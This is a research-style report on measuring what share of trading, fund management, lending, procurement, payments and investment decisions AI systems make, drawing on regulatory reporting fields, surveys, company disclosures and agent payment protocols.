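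Trading with "limited" human intervention can still involve quite a lot of it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that trading remains algorithmic when a person intervenes, as long as an algorithm set at least one of the order's parameters. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception under that definition. This description is not a measurement, but it suggests that the algorithmic share of professional trading would be well above half.

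The FCA's definition for its execution field is narrower and covers only systems that execute trades "without human intervention". If software chooses the price and a trader then has to approve each order, this would count as algorithmic trading under EU law, but a British firm might well report the trader as responsible for the execution. Shares based on the two definitions therefore aren't comparable.

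Even with one definition, algorithms' measured share of trading depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a hypothetical market has 100 trades of equal size, with algorithms on both sides of 40, on one side of another 40, and on neither side of the last 20. Algorithms took part in 80% of the trades but made 120 of the 200 purchases and sales, or 60%. If algorithms place ten orders for every one that leads to a purchase or sale, while people place only one, algorithms account for 1,200 of 1,280 orders, or 94%. Readers need to know which of these was counted before comparing published figures.

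All of these figures overstate how much algorithms control, because most of the choices they include are about how to trade rather than what to own. Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares in a railway company. An execution algorithm splits the purchase into 2,000 orders of 500 shares and spreads them over the day to avoid driving up the price. For all 2,000 trades, field 59 would show an algorithm and field 57 would show the manager. The algorithm might save the fund a fraction of a percent, but the manager decided to invest future pensioners' savings in the railway.

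AI's share in field 57 could be high even if AI directed a smaller share of investment. A market-making algorithm, which constantly offers to buy and sell the same shares, may trade €1 billion in a day and own almost nothing by the evening. Its turnover could outweigh slower decisions in any combined measure of AI control.

There is little direct evidence on AI in trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey of 728 financial firms from the third quarter of 2025. The firms described 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development. The main uses included drafting text, processing data and writing code. Only 10 uses were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop.

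These numbers are hard to reconcile with ESMA's announcement of its briefing a week earlier, in which ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. One possible reason is that the survey counted uses rather than money, so a system that trades billions of euros counted the same as a translation tool. The sample was also unusual. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the firms and Germany only 10, and a third of all respondents had ten or fewer staff. Some firms may also not count the statistical models they have used for years as AI. The survey is good evidence that most financial firms were not handing trading to AI in 2025, but it can't show how much trading AI decided.

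### Funds that say they use AI

For investment funds, the natural measure is the value of the assets they manage, since a fund may hold shares for years without trading them. But it is hard to find out which funds AI runs. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds for mentions of artificial intelligence or machine learning in 22 languages. ESMA's researchers then read the matches to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that only invest in AI companies.

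ESMA found 145 funds that had used AI at some point since 2020. The number on the market peaked at 115 in mid-2023 and fell to 106 by early 2024. Together these held just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS, the main type of EU fund sold to the public. In the United States, a similar search by Praxmarer and Simon, which ESMA cites, found 103 such funds among 44,582.

Most of these funds used AI to help a manager. ESMA judged that AI was the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of them. It counted a fund as AI-driven if the fund picked shares primarily through an AI scoring model, but not if its manager used machine learning "to help identify stocks". The AI-driven funds held 5% of the group's assets, roughly €650 million, or about 0.006% of the €10.8 trillion in UCITS.

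The 0.006% figure covers only funds that advertise AI as their method, so the true share is probably higher. In surveys that ESMA cites, 54% of asset managers worldwide used AI in their investment strategies or research, and 14% considered it a key part of their process. Much of this use doesn't appear in fund documents, which describe a fund's strategy and not the software behind each step. Some funds, however, may exaggerate their use of AI to attract customers. ESMA acknowledges that its classification was partly subjective, because the documents often don't make clear how much human judgement is involved. Its data end in early 2024, when only one fund mentioned using generative AI.

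Transaction reports can't fill this gap in the UK because the new rules exempt some fund managers from reporting. When an exempt manager trades through a broker, the broker's report can identify the management company as the decision-maker but has no field for the company's algorithm. A better approach would be to ask fund companies how often managers reject the trades their models propose, then apply the tests of effective review to a sample.

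### Automated advice

Robo-advisers are automated advice services that invest small savers' money with little or no contact with staff. ESMA's survey recorded only two uses of AI in robo-advice. That count doesn't measure how much money these services manage, and services that run on fixed rules might not have counted as AI.

How an automated investment service's decisions appear in transaction reports depends on its contract with the saver. If the saver gives it a discretionary mandate, the service makes the investment decisions and must identify its algorithm in field 57. If it only recommends a purchase and the saver taps "accept", the saver makes the decision and the field is blank. The software and the portfolio might be the same in both cases, and the saver may have accepted the recommendation within seconds.

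Many of these decisions may not count as AI's even when software makes every trade. Suppose a service uses a questionnaire to sort its customers into five portfolios that its staff designed. The staff have chosen what each type of customer will own, and the software only applies their choices. If a learned model designed a separate portfolio for each customer, the assets would belong in the AI decision share. Statisticians need to find out whether staff or a model designed the portfolios, as well as how much money is in them.

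### Portfolios run by language-model agents

Much of the research on AI agents that manage portfolios involves no customers' money, so it shows what agents can do but doesn't count towards the assets that AI controls. For example, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran language models for 50 days on live data from stock and prediction markets, and found that success in one market didn't carry over to the other. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents traded shares and cryptocurrencies profitably, but that results depended heavily on how researchers had designed the agent around the model.

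A system's description can also mislead readers about what made its decisions. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a trading system in which language-model analysts report to a coordinator that sets the weight of each share. Between March and August 2026, the system ran an account with simulated money on deterministic fallbacks, meaning fixed rules in place of the language models' judgements. The account gained 34.5%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. Jia and colleagues tested the versions with working language models only by replaying past data. A statistician relying on the system's description would have wrongly attributed the account's six months of decisions to the language models.

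The best evidence on AI agents trading real money comes from DXRG, a company that runs trading platforms for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026. Users put 4,984 ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, each run by an agent built on the language model Qwen3. About every five minutes, each agent could buy or sell one of 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that mostly began as jokes, or do nothing. The agents traded about $20 million in total, and only 16% of the accounts finished in profit.

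The agents ran 7.5 million times but took only about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or one for every 25 runs. A count of trades would leave out the other runs, in which the agent usually chose to do nothing, just as a count of loans leaves out rejected applications.

Measured by transaction, the AI decision share in this tournament was close to 100%, since no person approved individual trades. But each user set their agent's policy by adjusting five sliders, including risk, trade size and trading frequency, and could add written instructions. When the two conflicted, the sliders took precedence. When an owner chose the lowest activity setting but insisted in writing on frequent trading, the agent traded more than others on that setting, but only within the slider's limits.

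DXRG's later platform, where agents mostly trade with simulated money, shows in more detail who influences what. Agents there can borrow to enlarge their bets, and how much they borrowed depended mainly on the user's settings. When users named a figure in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. Market conditions made almost no difference, and the typical agent took positions five times as large as the money behind them in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

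The platform's designers partly determined what the agents bought by choosing which coins to show them. Agents saw a short list that included the day's three biggest risers. Barton and colleagues found that agents chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which wasn't on the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. The agents traded mostly with simulated money.

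If a regulator extended field 57 to these platforms, every trade would carry an agent's code. To find out how much the agents controlled, the regulator would also need the users' settings and the list of coins shown to each agent.

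## Measuring AI's share of lending decisions

EU investment firms must name the person or algorithm behind an investment decision, but lenders generally don't have to do this for their decisions. The evidence on AI in lending comes from US mortgage records, companies' own announcements and surveys of financial firms. Their headline figures range from 2% to more than 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

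### From application to collection

Suppose a homeowner asks an online lender for $10,000 to repair a roof. A model can make a decision at six points:

1. It checks whether the homeowner is eligible to apply, for example by confirming a minimum income.
2. It calculates a score, here a 6% chance that the homeowner won't repay.
3. It sets the price, an interest rate of 14%.
4. It sets a limit and offers $7,000 instead of $10,000.
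5. It approves the loan once the homeowner's identity and payslips check out, and the lender pays out the money.
6. If the homeowner later misses a payment, it chooses between a reminder, smaller instalments and a debt collector.

If an employee took over only at the fifth point, a count of approvals would class the loan as a human decision, even though a model had set the rate and withheld $3,000. A credit score alone can settle the outcome, as the EU's top court recognised in its SCHUFA ruling. Collection also affects where money goes, because accepting smaller instalments leaves the lender's money with the borrower for longer.

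An ideal record would name the decision-maker at all six points. The existing sources mostly cover the score and the approval.

### US mortgage records

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most US mortgage lenders to report each application and its outcome. FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, published the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules in eCFR's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* require a lender that evaluated an application with an automated underwriting system to report the system's name and result.

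A discussion on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quotes the rule's definition of such a system, which covers only tools developed by a federal insurer or guarantor of loans or by a securitizer, a company that packages loans into securities for investors. The best-known tools belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders. If a bank builds its own model and uses it to decide every mortgage, the model doesn't appear in the field for the system's name.

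The records are enough to calculate the share of applications, by number or by value, that lenders put through a named system, and how often the lender's decision matched the system's result. As an invented example, suppose lenders receive 1,000 applications and put 800 of them (80%) through a named system, which gives 700 a favourable result and 100 an unfavourable one. If lenders approve 665 of the 700 and refuse 85 of the 100, their decisions match the system's results in 750 of the 800 cases, or 94%.

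These figures are consistent with an AI decision share anywhere from zero to 95%. The share is zero if staff properly reviewed all 750 cases and decided the other 200 applications themselves. It is 95% if staff reviewed none of the 750 and the lenders' own models decided the other 200.

Only regulators can make the second calculation, because the public files list the system but omit its result. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* says the published records are modified to protect consumers' privacy.

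Even regulators would have to interpret the results carefully, because a system can give one result for the borrower's risk and another for whether Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy the loan. A lender that approves an "ineligible" loan may plan to keep it, so the approval isn't necessarily an override. The CFPB's *Filing instructions guide for HMDA data collected in 2018* (2017) also includes a code for an "Unknown" result.

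Staff can also influence the result. A question in BankersOnline's *Reporting loans with two AUS reports* is about an underwriter who ran one application through two automated underwriting systems to try to get it approved. The official interpretation has rules for which result to report in such cases. An application can therefore look as if the lender simply followed a system's result, even though an employee tried more than one system to get an approval.

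Institutions that buy a mortgage from another lender don't have to report an automated underwriting system for it. This avoids counting the original decision twice, but the data then don't show whether software chose which loans to buy. The FFIEC kept the required fields for 2026 the same as for 2025, so a new form wouldn't cause a jump in a yearly series between those years.

### Upstart's automation rate

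Upstart is an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It publishes the share of its loans that are fully automated, which Upstart (2026) describes as "no human intervention by Upstart". The figures for the third quarter of each year come from Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2026), Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025) and Upstart's latest results:

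| Third quarter | Loans | Value | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 188,149 | $1.6 billion | over 90% |
| 2025 | about 428,000 | $2.9 billion | 91% |
| 2026 | 574,089 | $4.1 billion | more than 90% |

Upstart's automation rate hardly moved, but the number of automated loans roughly tripled, from about 170,000 to more than 516,000. One company's automation rate can't show this kind of growth in AI lending. If Upstart took customers from lenders that rely on staff, AI's share of all consumer lending would rise while Upstart's own rate stayed the same.

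The 2026 figure is also less informative than the 2025 one. It comes from the standard company description at the end of the press release, not from the list of quarterly results. "More than 90%" would remain true if the rate rose from 91% to 99%.

Because of the words "by Upstart", a loan counted as automated may still have been reviewed by staff at the bank that makes it, although a bank that pays for instant decisions has little reason to add a review. Human intervention also doesn't necessarily mean that a person made the decision. If an Upstart employee only checks that a payslip is genuine, the loan doesn't count as automated, even if the model decided everything else.

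The rate covers only applications that became loans. Upstart received more than two million applications in the third quarter of 2025 (StockStory, 2025), so roughly four in five did not lead to a loan. Some applicants will have turned down an offer, and the models will have rejected others. If software handled all the applications that did not lead to a loan without staff, it decided about 98% of the total.

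### The Bank of England and FCA survey

The Bank of England and the FCA jointly survey financial firms about their use of AI. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and 105 answered the full survey, which included questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports how many of the full respondents had deployed agents at each level of autonomy:

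| What the agents do | Firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions by people | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Firms could report agents at several levels. The 2% is about two of 105 firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving outcomes for customers, the category closest to granting a loan.

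The third edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms and found that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank described 24% "of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that people handled critical or ambiguous decisions. Read literally, that is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. The 2% in this edition is a share of use cases, while the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same between 2024 and 2026.

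Neither edition measures lending decisions. The 2026 questions about agents may miss the models that lenders have used longest. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and suits tasks such as credit scoring, was the most common type of model in 2024, with 32% of use cases. A bank could use such a model to refuse thousands of applicants and still truthfully report that it had no autonomous agents.

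Counting firms also gives a small building society the same weight as a large bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten respondents had 43% of all AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe only the firms that took part.

The survey gives a reason to doubt that human review is always effective. Among firms that built their own systems, 77% relied on deep technical understanding to oversee them, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, most firms relied instead on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A loan officer who doesn't know how the model works can still reject a bad application, but will find it harder to tell when the model is wrong. In guidance published the same month, the FCA asked firms not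 to treat human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

### Why the measures disagree

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 299 of 300 banks in a global survey used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 41% used agents for decision-making. SAS and Microsoft, which sell technology to banks, were behind the research and had an interest in making AI look widespread. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) states that 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents.

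| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT-Online | Banks that use any AI in credit and risk decisions | 299 of 300 |
| Upstart, 2026 | Loans made with no intervention by Upstart's staff | more than 90% |
| DIGIT | UK firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI use cases that are fully autonomous | 2% |

All four could be accurate. A bank that uses one model to suggest interest rates counts fully towards the first figure, while a model that decides 500,000 loans counts as only one use case. To calculate AI's share of decisions from use cases, the Bank and the FCA would need to ask firms how many loans each system decided, how much money was involved and how staff reviewed the outcomes.

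The type of borrower also makes a large difference. The average Upstart loan in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7,100, so a $7 million loan to a company is as large as roughly 1,000 of them combined. Company loans are fewer and less alike, so banks have more reason to have staff examine each one, and models have less data to learn from.

A little evidence suggests that judgement still matters in business lending. The Cyprus Mail's *Eurozone banks tighten lending as business and housing loan demand falls* (2026) reports that in the European Central Bank's October 2026 survey, most banks had no specific numerical criteria for loans connected with AI, and a few considered borrowers' AI risks in qualitative assessments. Someone at those banks probably thought about each case, though a language model can also write a qualitative assessment. A high automation rate for consumer loans is therefore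 a poor guide to a bank's lending as a whole.

### Risk appetite and funding

Even where a model decides every loan, people usually decide how much risk the lender will take and where its money comes from. In the third quarter of 2026, the share of euro area banks that tightened their standards for business loans exceeded the share that loosened them by 9 percentage points. The Cyprus Mail reports that the banks tightened mainly because they saw more risk and were less willing to accept it. They also rejected a larger share of applications. If software issued some of those rejections, it may have been applying a stricter policy that managers chose.

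In 2024, Upstart agreed a deal for the investment firm Blue Owl to buy $2 billion of loans, Quartr reports. That was more than the $1.6 billion that the quarter's 188,149 borrowers received. The deal counts as one decision, so it hardly affects the AI share of decisions, but without such deals the models would have much less money to lend.

Models may also set the lender's risk appetite and funding. When a board lowers its appetite for risk, it is often reacting to loss forecasts that software may have produced. Upstart's thresholds became stricter in the third quarter of 2025, and StockStory reports that management called rapid tuning to economic conditions a "foundational capability" of its AI. In the SAS and Microsoft research, 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, though both companies have a commercial interest in that forecast. The research also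 covered banks' treasury decisions, which include how they manage their funding.

Lenders could settle the question by logging every change to their cut-off scores, limits and funding plans. The log would record whether a person or a model proposed each change, what information the board saw, and whether the board ever rejected or altered a proposal. A board that accepted every proposal for three years without asking for an alternative would have to show that its review was effective.

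### An estimate for one marketplace

The data support a reasonable estimate of AI's share only for the loans that Upstart arranges, which are a small and unusual market. The third quarter of 2025 is the best period to use because its data include an exact automation rate and a breakdown by loan type.

AI decided about 91% of the loans by number. The true share could be as high as 100% if staff didn't effectively review the other 9%. It could be below 91% only if partner banks' staff reviewed some of the automated loans, or if fixed rules rather than learned models decided some of them.

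AI's share by value is less certain because Upstart's staff may handle the larger loans. StockStory reports that only 20% of Upstart's home equity credit lines, which borrowers secure against their homes, received instant approval. But Fintool puts home lending at $72 million and car loans at $128 million, together about 7% of the $2.9 billion total, so the result depends mainly on personal loans. AI's share by value would also be 91% if staff-handled loans were the same average size as automated ones, 83% if they were twice as large, and 77% if they were three times as large. These multiples are assumptions, since the published rate has no breakdown by loan size.

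AI's estimated share of approvals for loans that Upstart's customers took out is therefore 91% by number (range 91% to 100%) and about 83% by value (range 77% to 100%). Both ranges assume that partner banks' staff did not review the automated loans and that learned models decided them. These figures can't be extended to American consumer credit in general, because Upstart built its business around automating lending decisions.

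## Measuring AI's share of purchasing and company investment

As with lending, companies generally don't have to report who or what decided a purchase. Official statistics record what firms, governments and households bought and how much they paid. Any estimate of the share of this spending decided by AI would have to come from companies' purchasing records, government contracts or, most promisingly, the marks that payment systems attach to purchases by AI agents. The evidence on company investment is the weakest.

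### Negotiating with suppliers

Some large buyers use software to negotiate with suppliers. The buyer sets the terms it will accept, and the software exchanges offers with the supplier until they agree or the talks fail.

If a person has to approve the contract and seriously considers it, the software is only advising. Software that can conclude the contract itself decides something, but perhaps not much. Suppose a supermarket chain's staff choose a supplier of paper bags, fix the quantity and let the software agree any price from $950,000 to $1 million. It settles on $970,000. Staff had already decided to spend at least $950,000 with this supplier, so the software had discretion over at most $50,000. If it had also picked the supplier from fifty candidates, the whole $970,000 would belong in the AI decision share.

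A company could work out its share by recording who chose the supplier, who agreed the price and who approved the contract for each order. Here are invented figures for a manufacturer that buys €100 million of supplies in a year:

| How the manufacturer bought | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff chose the supplier and agreed the price | €50 million |
| Staff chose the supplier and software negotiated the price | €24 million |
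| Software recommended the supplier and staff approved | €20 million |
| Software chose the supplier and concluded the contract | €6 million |

Software took part in half of this spending, but the AI decision share could be as low as 6%. If tests showed that staff had effectively reviewed only €8 million of the €20 million they approved, the share would rise to 18%. The €24 million needs a separate line because people decided everything except the price, which AI set.

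Savings figures from companies that sell negotiation software can't replace these records, because a 3% saving shows that the software got a better price but not how much purchasing it decided. A statistical office could ask a sample of large firms for the four amounts in the table, since firms already keep purchasing records for their auditors. Without such a survey, a few companies' experiences aren't enough to estimate an economy-wide figure.

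### Albania's AI minister

The best-known government case is Albania's. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named a virtual minister, Diella, to oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). A week later, the avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* cites a decree of 19 September that made Rama responsible for Diella. Rama has said that the government is delegating only fast data processing to the system, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

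The promised procurement system does not exist yet. At a press conference that the Albanian Government published in 2026, Rama said that experts had drafted 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had no objection to them, and building could begin. El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's role in tenders still unclear almost a year after the appointment. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development. Rama wants to finish the reform in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). AI's share of Albanian procurement decisions therefore appears to be zero or close to it, more than a year after the announcement.

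It is unclear whether the finished system will decide or advise. At the press conference, Rama said Diella would draft technical specifications, calculate the maximum budget for each tender and evaluate the bids, using data from more than 40 public registries. If officials signed whatever it proposed, AI would be deciding. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. But Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes the AI in the same plan as analysing risk and preparing documents, which sounds more like advice.

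Preparing the tender documents can matter more than scoring the bids, though. If the law requires the cheapest qualifying bid to win, scoring is mostly arithmetic, and the specification determines who qualifies. If a road-repair specification requires a machine that only one local firm owns, the winner is more or less decided before anyone bids. Statisticians should therefore ask who wrote the specification as well as who ranked the bids.

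Rama now says that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. This lets losing bidders challenge a result, but it doesn't mean that humans effectively review every award. If losing bidders contested 5 tenders in 100 and officials reopened only those, the system could still have decided the other 95 alone.

Official records could also overstate AI's role. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contracts did not include Diella's development, and nobody had been indicted by August 2026. El País Uruguay reports no sign that anyone had misused the platform. But anyone able to alter a procurement system's data or rules could pick the winner of a tender while AI was recorded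 as the decision-maker. To detect this, an auditor would need the log of changes to the software as well as the list of awards.

### Registers of government AI

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. These registers are a good way to find procurement systems, but counting their entries, like counting use cases in finance, doesn't measure how much money each system handles.

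A register can also list systems that are not in operation. In September 2025, a register that relied on the Albanian government's announcement would have listed a system overseeing all public procurement, though Albania had no such system running. To help measure AI's share of procurement, each entry would need the value of the contracts that passed through the system in the past year, the step at which it was used, and how often officials changed its proposal before the award. A statistician could then add up the value of the contracts that AI decided and divide by total procurement.

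### How a payment shows that an agent made it

An ordinary card payment record shows the card, the merchant and the amount, but not whether a person or an AI agent chose the goods. Today's payment systems assume a human is present at checkout, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are attempts to change this, and both companies have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance to standardise. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may spend.

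AP2 has two modes. In the "human present" mode, the user sees the final basket and price and signs both mandates. In the "human not present" mode, the user signs an open mandate in advance that contains only limits, such as a budget. The agent later fills a basket and signs the final mandates with its own digital key. The companies that check the payment receive the agent's signature and the user's limits, so they can tell the two modes apart.

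Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) makes the same distinction with a tennis example. A user who approves three balls for $5.99 has made the decision, and the agent only forwards it, whereas a user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop has delegated the choice of products. The payment system can enforce the spending limit and the shop. Descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent could buy the wrong racket without breaking any rule that a machine checks.

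These marks are the closest equivalent in household spending to field 57 in EU trade reports, but they will miss some purchases. If an agent operates a web browser and types in a saved card number, the purchase may look like one its owner made. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace its own procedure when the user approves the final basket, so many purchases that an agent suggested and a person approved will carry no mark. Leaving these out doesn't affect a count of unsupervised spending, but it does affect any estimate of how much spending agents influence. Card networks also aren't party to every AP2 payment, so no single company would hold all the records.

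Coverage is still at an early stage. Verifiable Intent was a draft in 2026. In November that year, Visa expanded a programme in which more than 140 participants were testing how to recognise, authenticate and process payments that agents start.

### How much agents are spending

In December 2025 Visa reported "hundreds" of such payments and predicted that millions of people would use agents to make purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months. Neither figure measures how many payments the partners handled.

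Mastercard's chief executive said on the company's third-quarter call in 2026 that agent payments were in their "early days" and not yet significant overall, though rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports 72 billion transactions and more than $4 trillion of payments in one quarter. Ten million agent payments would have been about 0.01% of those transactions, and a 1% share would have required 720 million.

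China has much larger numbers. Alipay (2026), the payment service of the Chinese company Ant Group, announced on 13 February that its AI Pay product had handled more than 120 million transactions in a week. On 26 May, Alipay (2026) reported a total of 300 million to date. That leaves at most 180 million for the roughly fifteen weeks between the announcements, or about 12 million a week. The February week, just before the Lunar New Year, was evidently exceptional, so multiplying it by 52 would greatly overstate the yearly total. In mid-September, Caijing's *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (2026) still reported 300 million, probably because Alipay had not released a newer total.

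For comparison, Alipay customers were making more than 100 million payments a day in January 2026 by tapping their phones on a terminal. AI Pay's later average was less than 2% of that.

Alipay's announcements also don't break down its figure by whether a person approved each payment, so the number of unsupervised payments could be anywhere from zero to 300 million. AI Pay includes purchases by voice command and food and drink orders placed by chatting with an assistant. Someone who asks for a particular coffee, sees the price and confirms it has made the decision, so these examples suggest that people approved a great many of the payments.

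Surveys indicate that most people aren't ready to let AI complete purchases for them. Mastercard reports that only one in ten are willing to let an agent do so, and a Visa survey found that 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle their payments. Both companies would profit from agent payments, which makes these low figures more believable than their forecasts. Kaushik mentions analysts' projections of trillions of dollars by 2030. These projections are a reason to start collecting data now, but they aren't evidence of what agents will spend.

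### Why web traffic is a poor proxy

Website owners can detect some agents, but agents' share of visits can differ greatly from their share of spending because they browse differently from people. Suppose a person visits 2 shops' websites and buys a $30 kettle, while an agent visits 38 and buys the same kettle. The agent accounts for 95% of the visits but half of the spending. If its owner only wanted a price comparison, it would make just as many visits and spend nothing.

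Traffic counts can also miss purchases. Users of Alibaba's Qwen app can order food and drink inside the app, without an agent opening the retailer's web page, and a site may mistake an agent using a browser for a human visitor. Traffic can overstate purchases as well, because much automated traffic comes from programs that collect text for search engines or AI training and buy nothing. Because the errors run in both directions, no fixed correction can convert visits into dollars.

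### Calculating unsupervised spending

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and payment mandates make it possible to define this figure precisely. It is the value of completed payments for which an agent signed the final mandate and no person approved the basket, minus refunds. Since AP2 records the user's budget in the open mandate, a payment company could also sort the total by spending limit. These are invented results for one network in one month:

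| Limit the user set | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 9,000,000 | $180 million |
| $51 to $500 | 900,000 | $180 million |
| $501 to $10,000 | 90,000 | $240 million |
| Over $10,000 | 2,000 | $100 million |
| Total | 9,992,000 | $700 million |

If the network handled $1.4 trillion that month, unsupervised agents spent 0.05% of it. About 90% of their payments had limits of $50 or less, but payments with limits above $500 made up almost half of the value. A single total would not show whether growth came from people letting agents buy more groceries or from companies letting agents buy machinery.

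The limit shows how much money the user was prepared to risk, not how much choice the agent had. An agent with $10,000 to spend on one model of laptop from one shop has less choice than an agent with $300 to spend on any birthday present. The statistics should also include each user's monthly total, since a user who signs thirty $50 mandates in a month has delegated $1,500.

Some payments in the table may not be AI decisions. Mastercard lists automatic restocking as a use of its autonomous mode, but an agent that reorders the same coffee whenever the tin runs low is following a rule its owner set. Visa's early pilots included paying company bills, and an agent that pays an invoice for goods a manager has already ordered does not decide what to buy.

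Other AI decisions would be missing because users approved the basket without really checking it. In Visa's shopping benchmark, which tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, the models failed 42.8% of runs and still bought or recommended something in 54% of those failures. So about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase or recommendation that didn't fit the customer's needs or that the model couldn't justify. The tasks were deliberately hard, and ordering a coffee is easier than choosing a television. But if users accepted all of a thousand televisions proposed by agents, we could reasonably suspect that many weren't checking. Payment companies could measure this by counting how often users change or reject a proposed basket.

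Card networks also record only part of company spending, because firms pay for many of their largest purchases by bank transfer. The figure would best describe purchases by households and small businesses.

### Investment in AI and investment by AI

When a company builds a data centre, it invests in AI. If an AI system chose the site, size and budget without effective human review, this would also be investment by AI. Companies are spending huge sums on data centres, but boards and executives still approve the spending, so even a large contribution from data centres to GDP growth is not evidence that AI decides where capital goes. Investment by AI could also go into things unrelated to AI, such as bakery ovens.

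An invented economy with $500 billion of company investment shows how far apart the two can be:

| | People decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, AI chips and AI software | $90 billion | $2 billion |
| Everything else | $400 billion | $8 billion |

Investment in AI is $92 billion, or about 18% of the total. Investment by AI is $10 billion, or 2%, and only $2 billion of that is invested in AI.

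AI can also produce investment goods without deciding what to invest in. Software that a company writes for its own use counts as capital formation. Visa told investors in July 2026 that product teams of ten or more people were shrinking to two to four people working with AI agents, and that teams using the new tools submitted 80% more code changes. Visa's chief executive said the agents carry out work under supervision. AI may be writing a growing share of Visa's software, but that doesn't show who decided which products to fund.

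Finding out who decides a company's investments requires looking at capital budgeting, the process by which the company chooses its long-term projects. Managers propose projects, analysts forecast the costs and returns, and a committee or board approves some of them. An AI system can shape the outcome before the vote. Suppose a board has $10 million and always picks the project with the highest forecast return. An AI system forecasts 12% for a new warehouse and 9% for refurbishing shops, so the board builds the warehouse. If the company's own analysts would have forecast 8% and 10%, the AI forecast redirected the $10 million from the shops to the warehouse, even though the directors voted on the decision.

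Asking finance chiefs whether they "use AI in capital budgeting" can't show how much AI influences investment decisions, because they would answer yes whether AI checked a proposal's spelling or produced the forecast that settled the vote. It would be more useful to ask about each company's ten largest recent projects: who proposed them, what produced the forecast, whether anyone made an independent forecast, and whether the board changed or rejected anything. Researchers should weight the answers by the money involved and also question the managers who write the proposals, because a finance chief may not know that a chatbot drafted one.

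AI developers can estimate from their usage records how often people hand over a whole task and how often they work through it with the model. A high rate of complete handovers in financial analysis would be a reason to examine who is making the decisions. But developers see only the request, not what the company does with the answer. One manager might hand over the entire business case for a factory that the board then rejects, while another might ask one short question whose answer settles a $50 million purchase. Usage data count conversations or computing, neither of which can be converted into dollars of investment.

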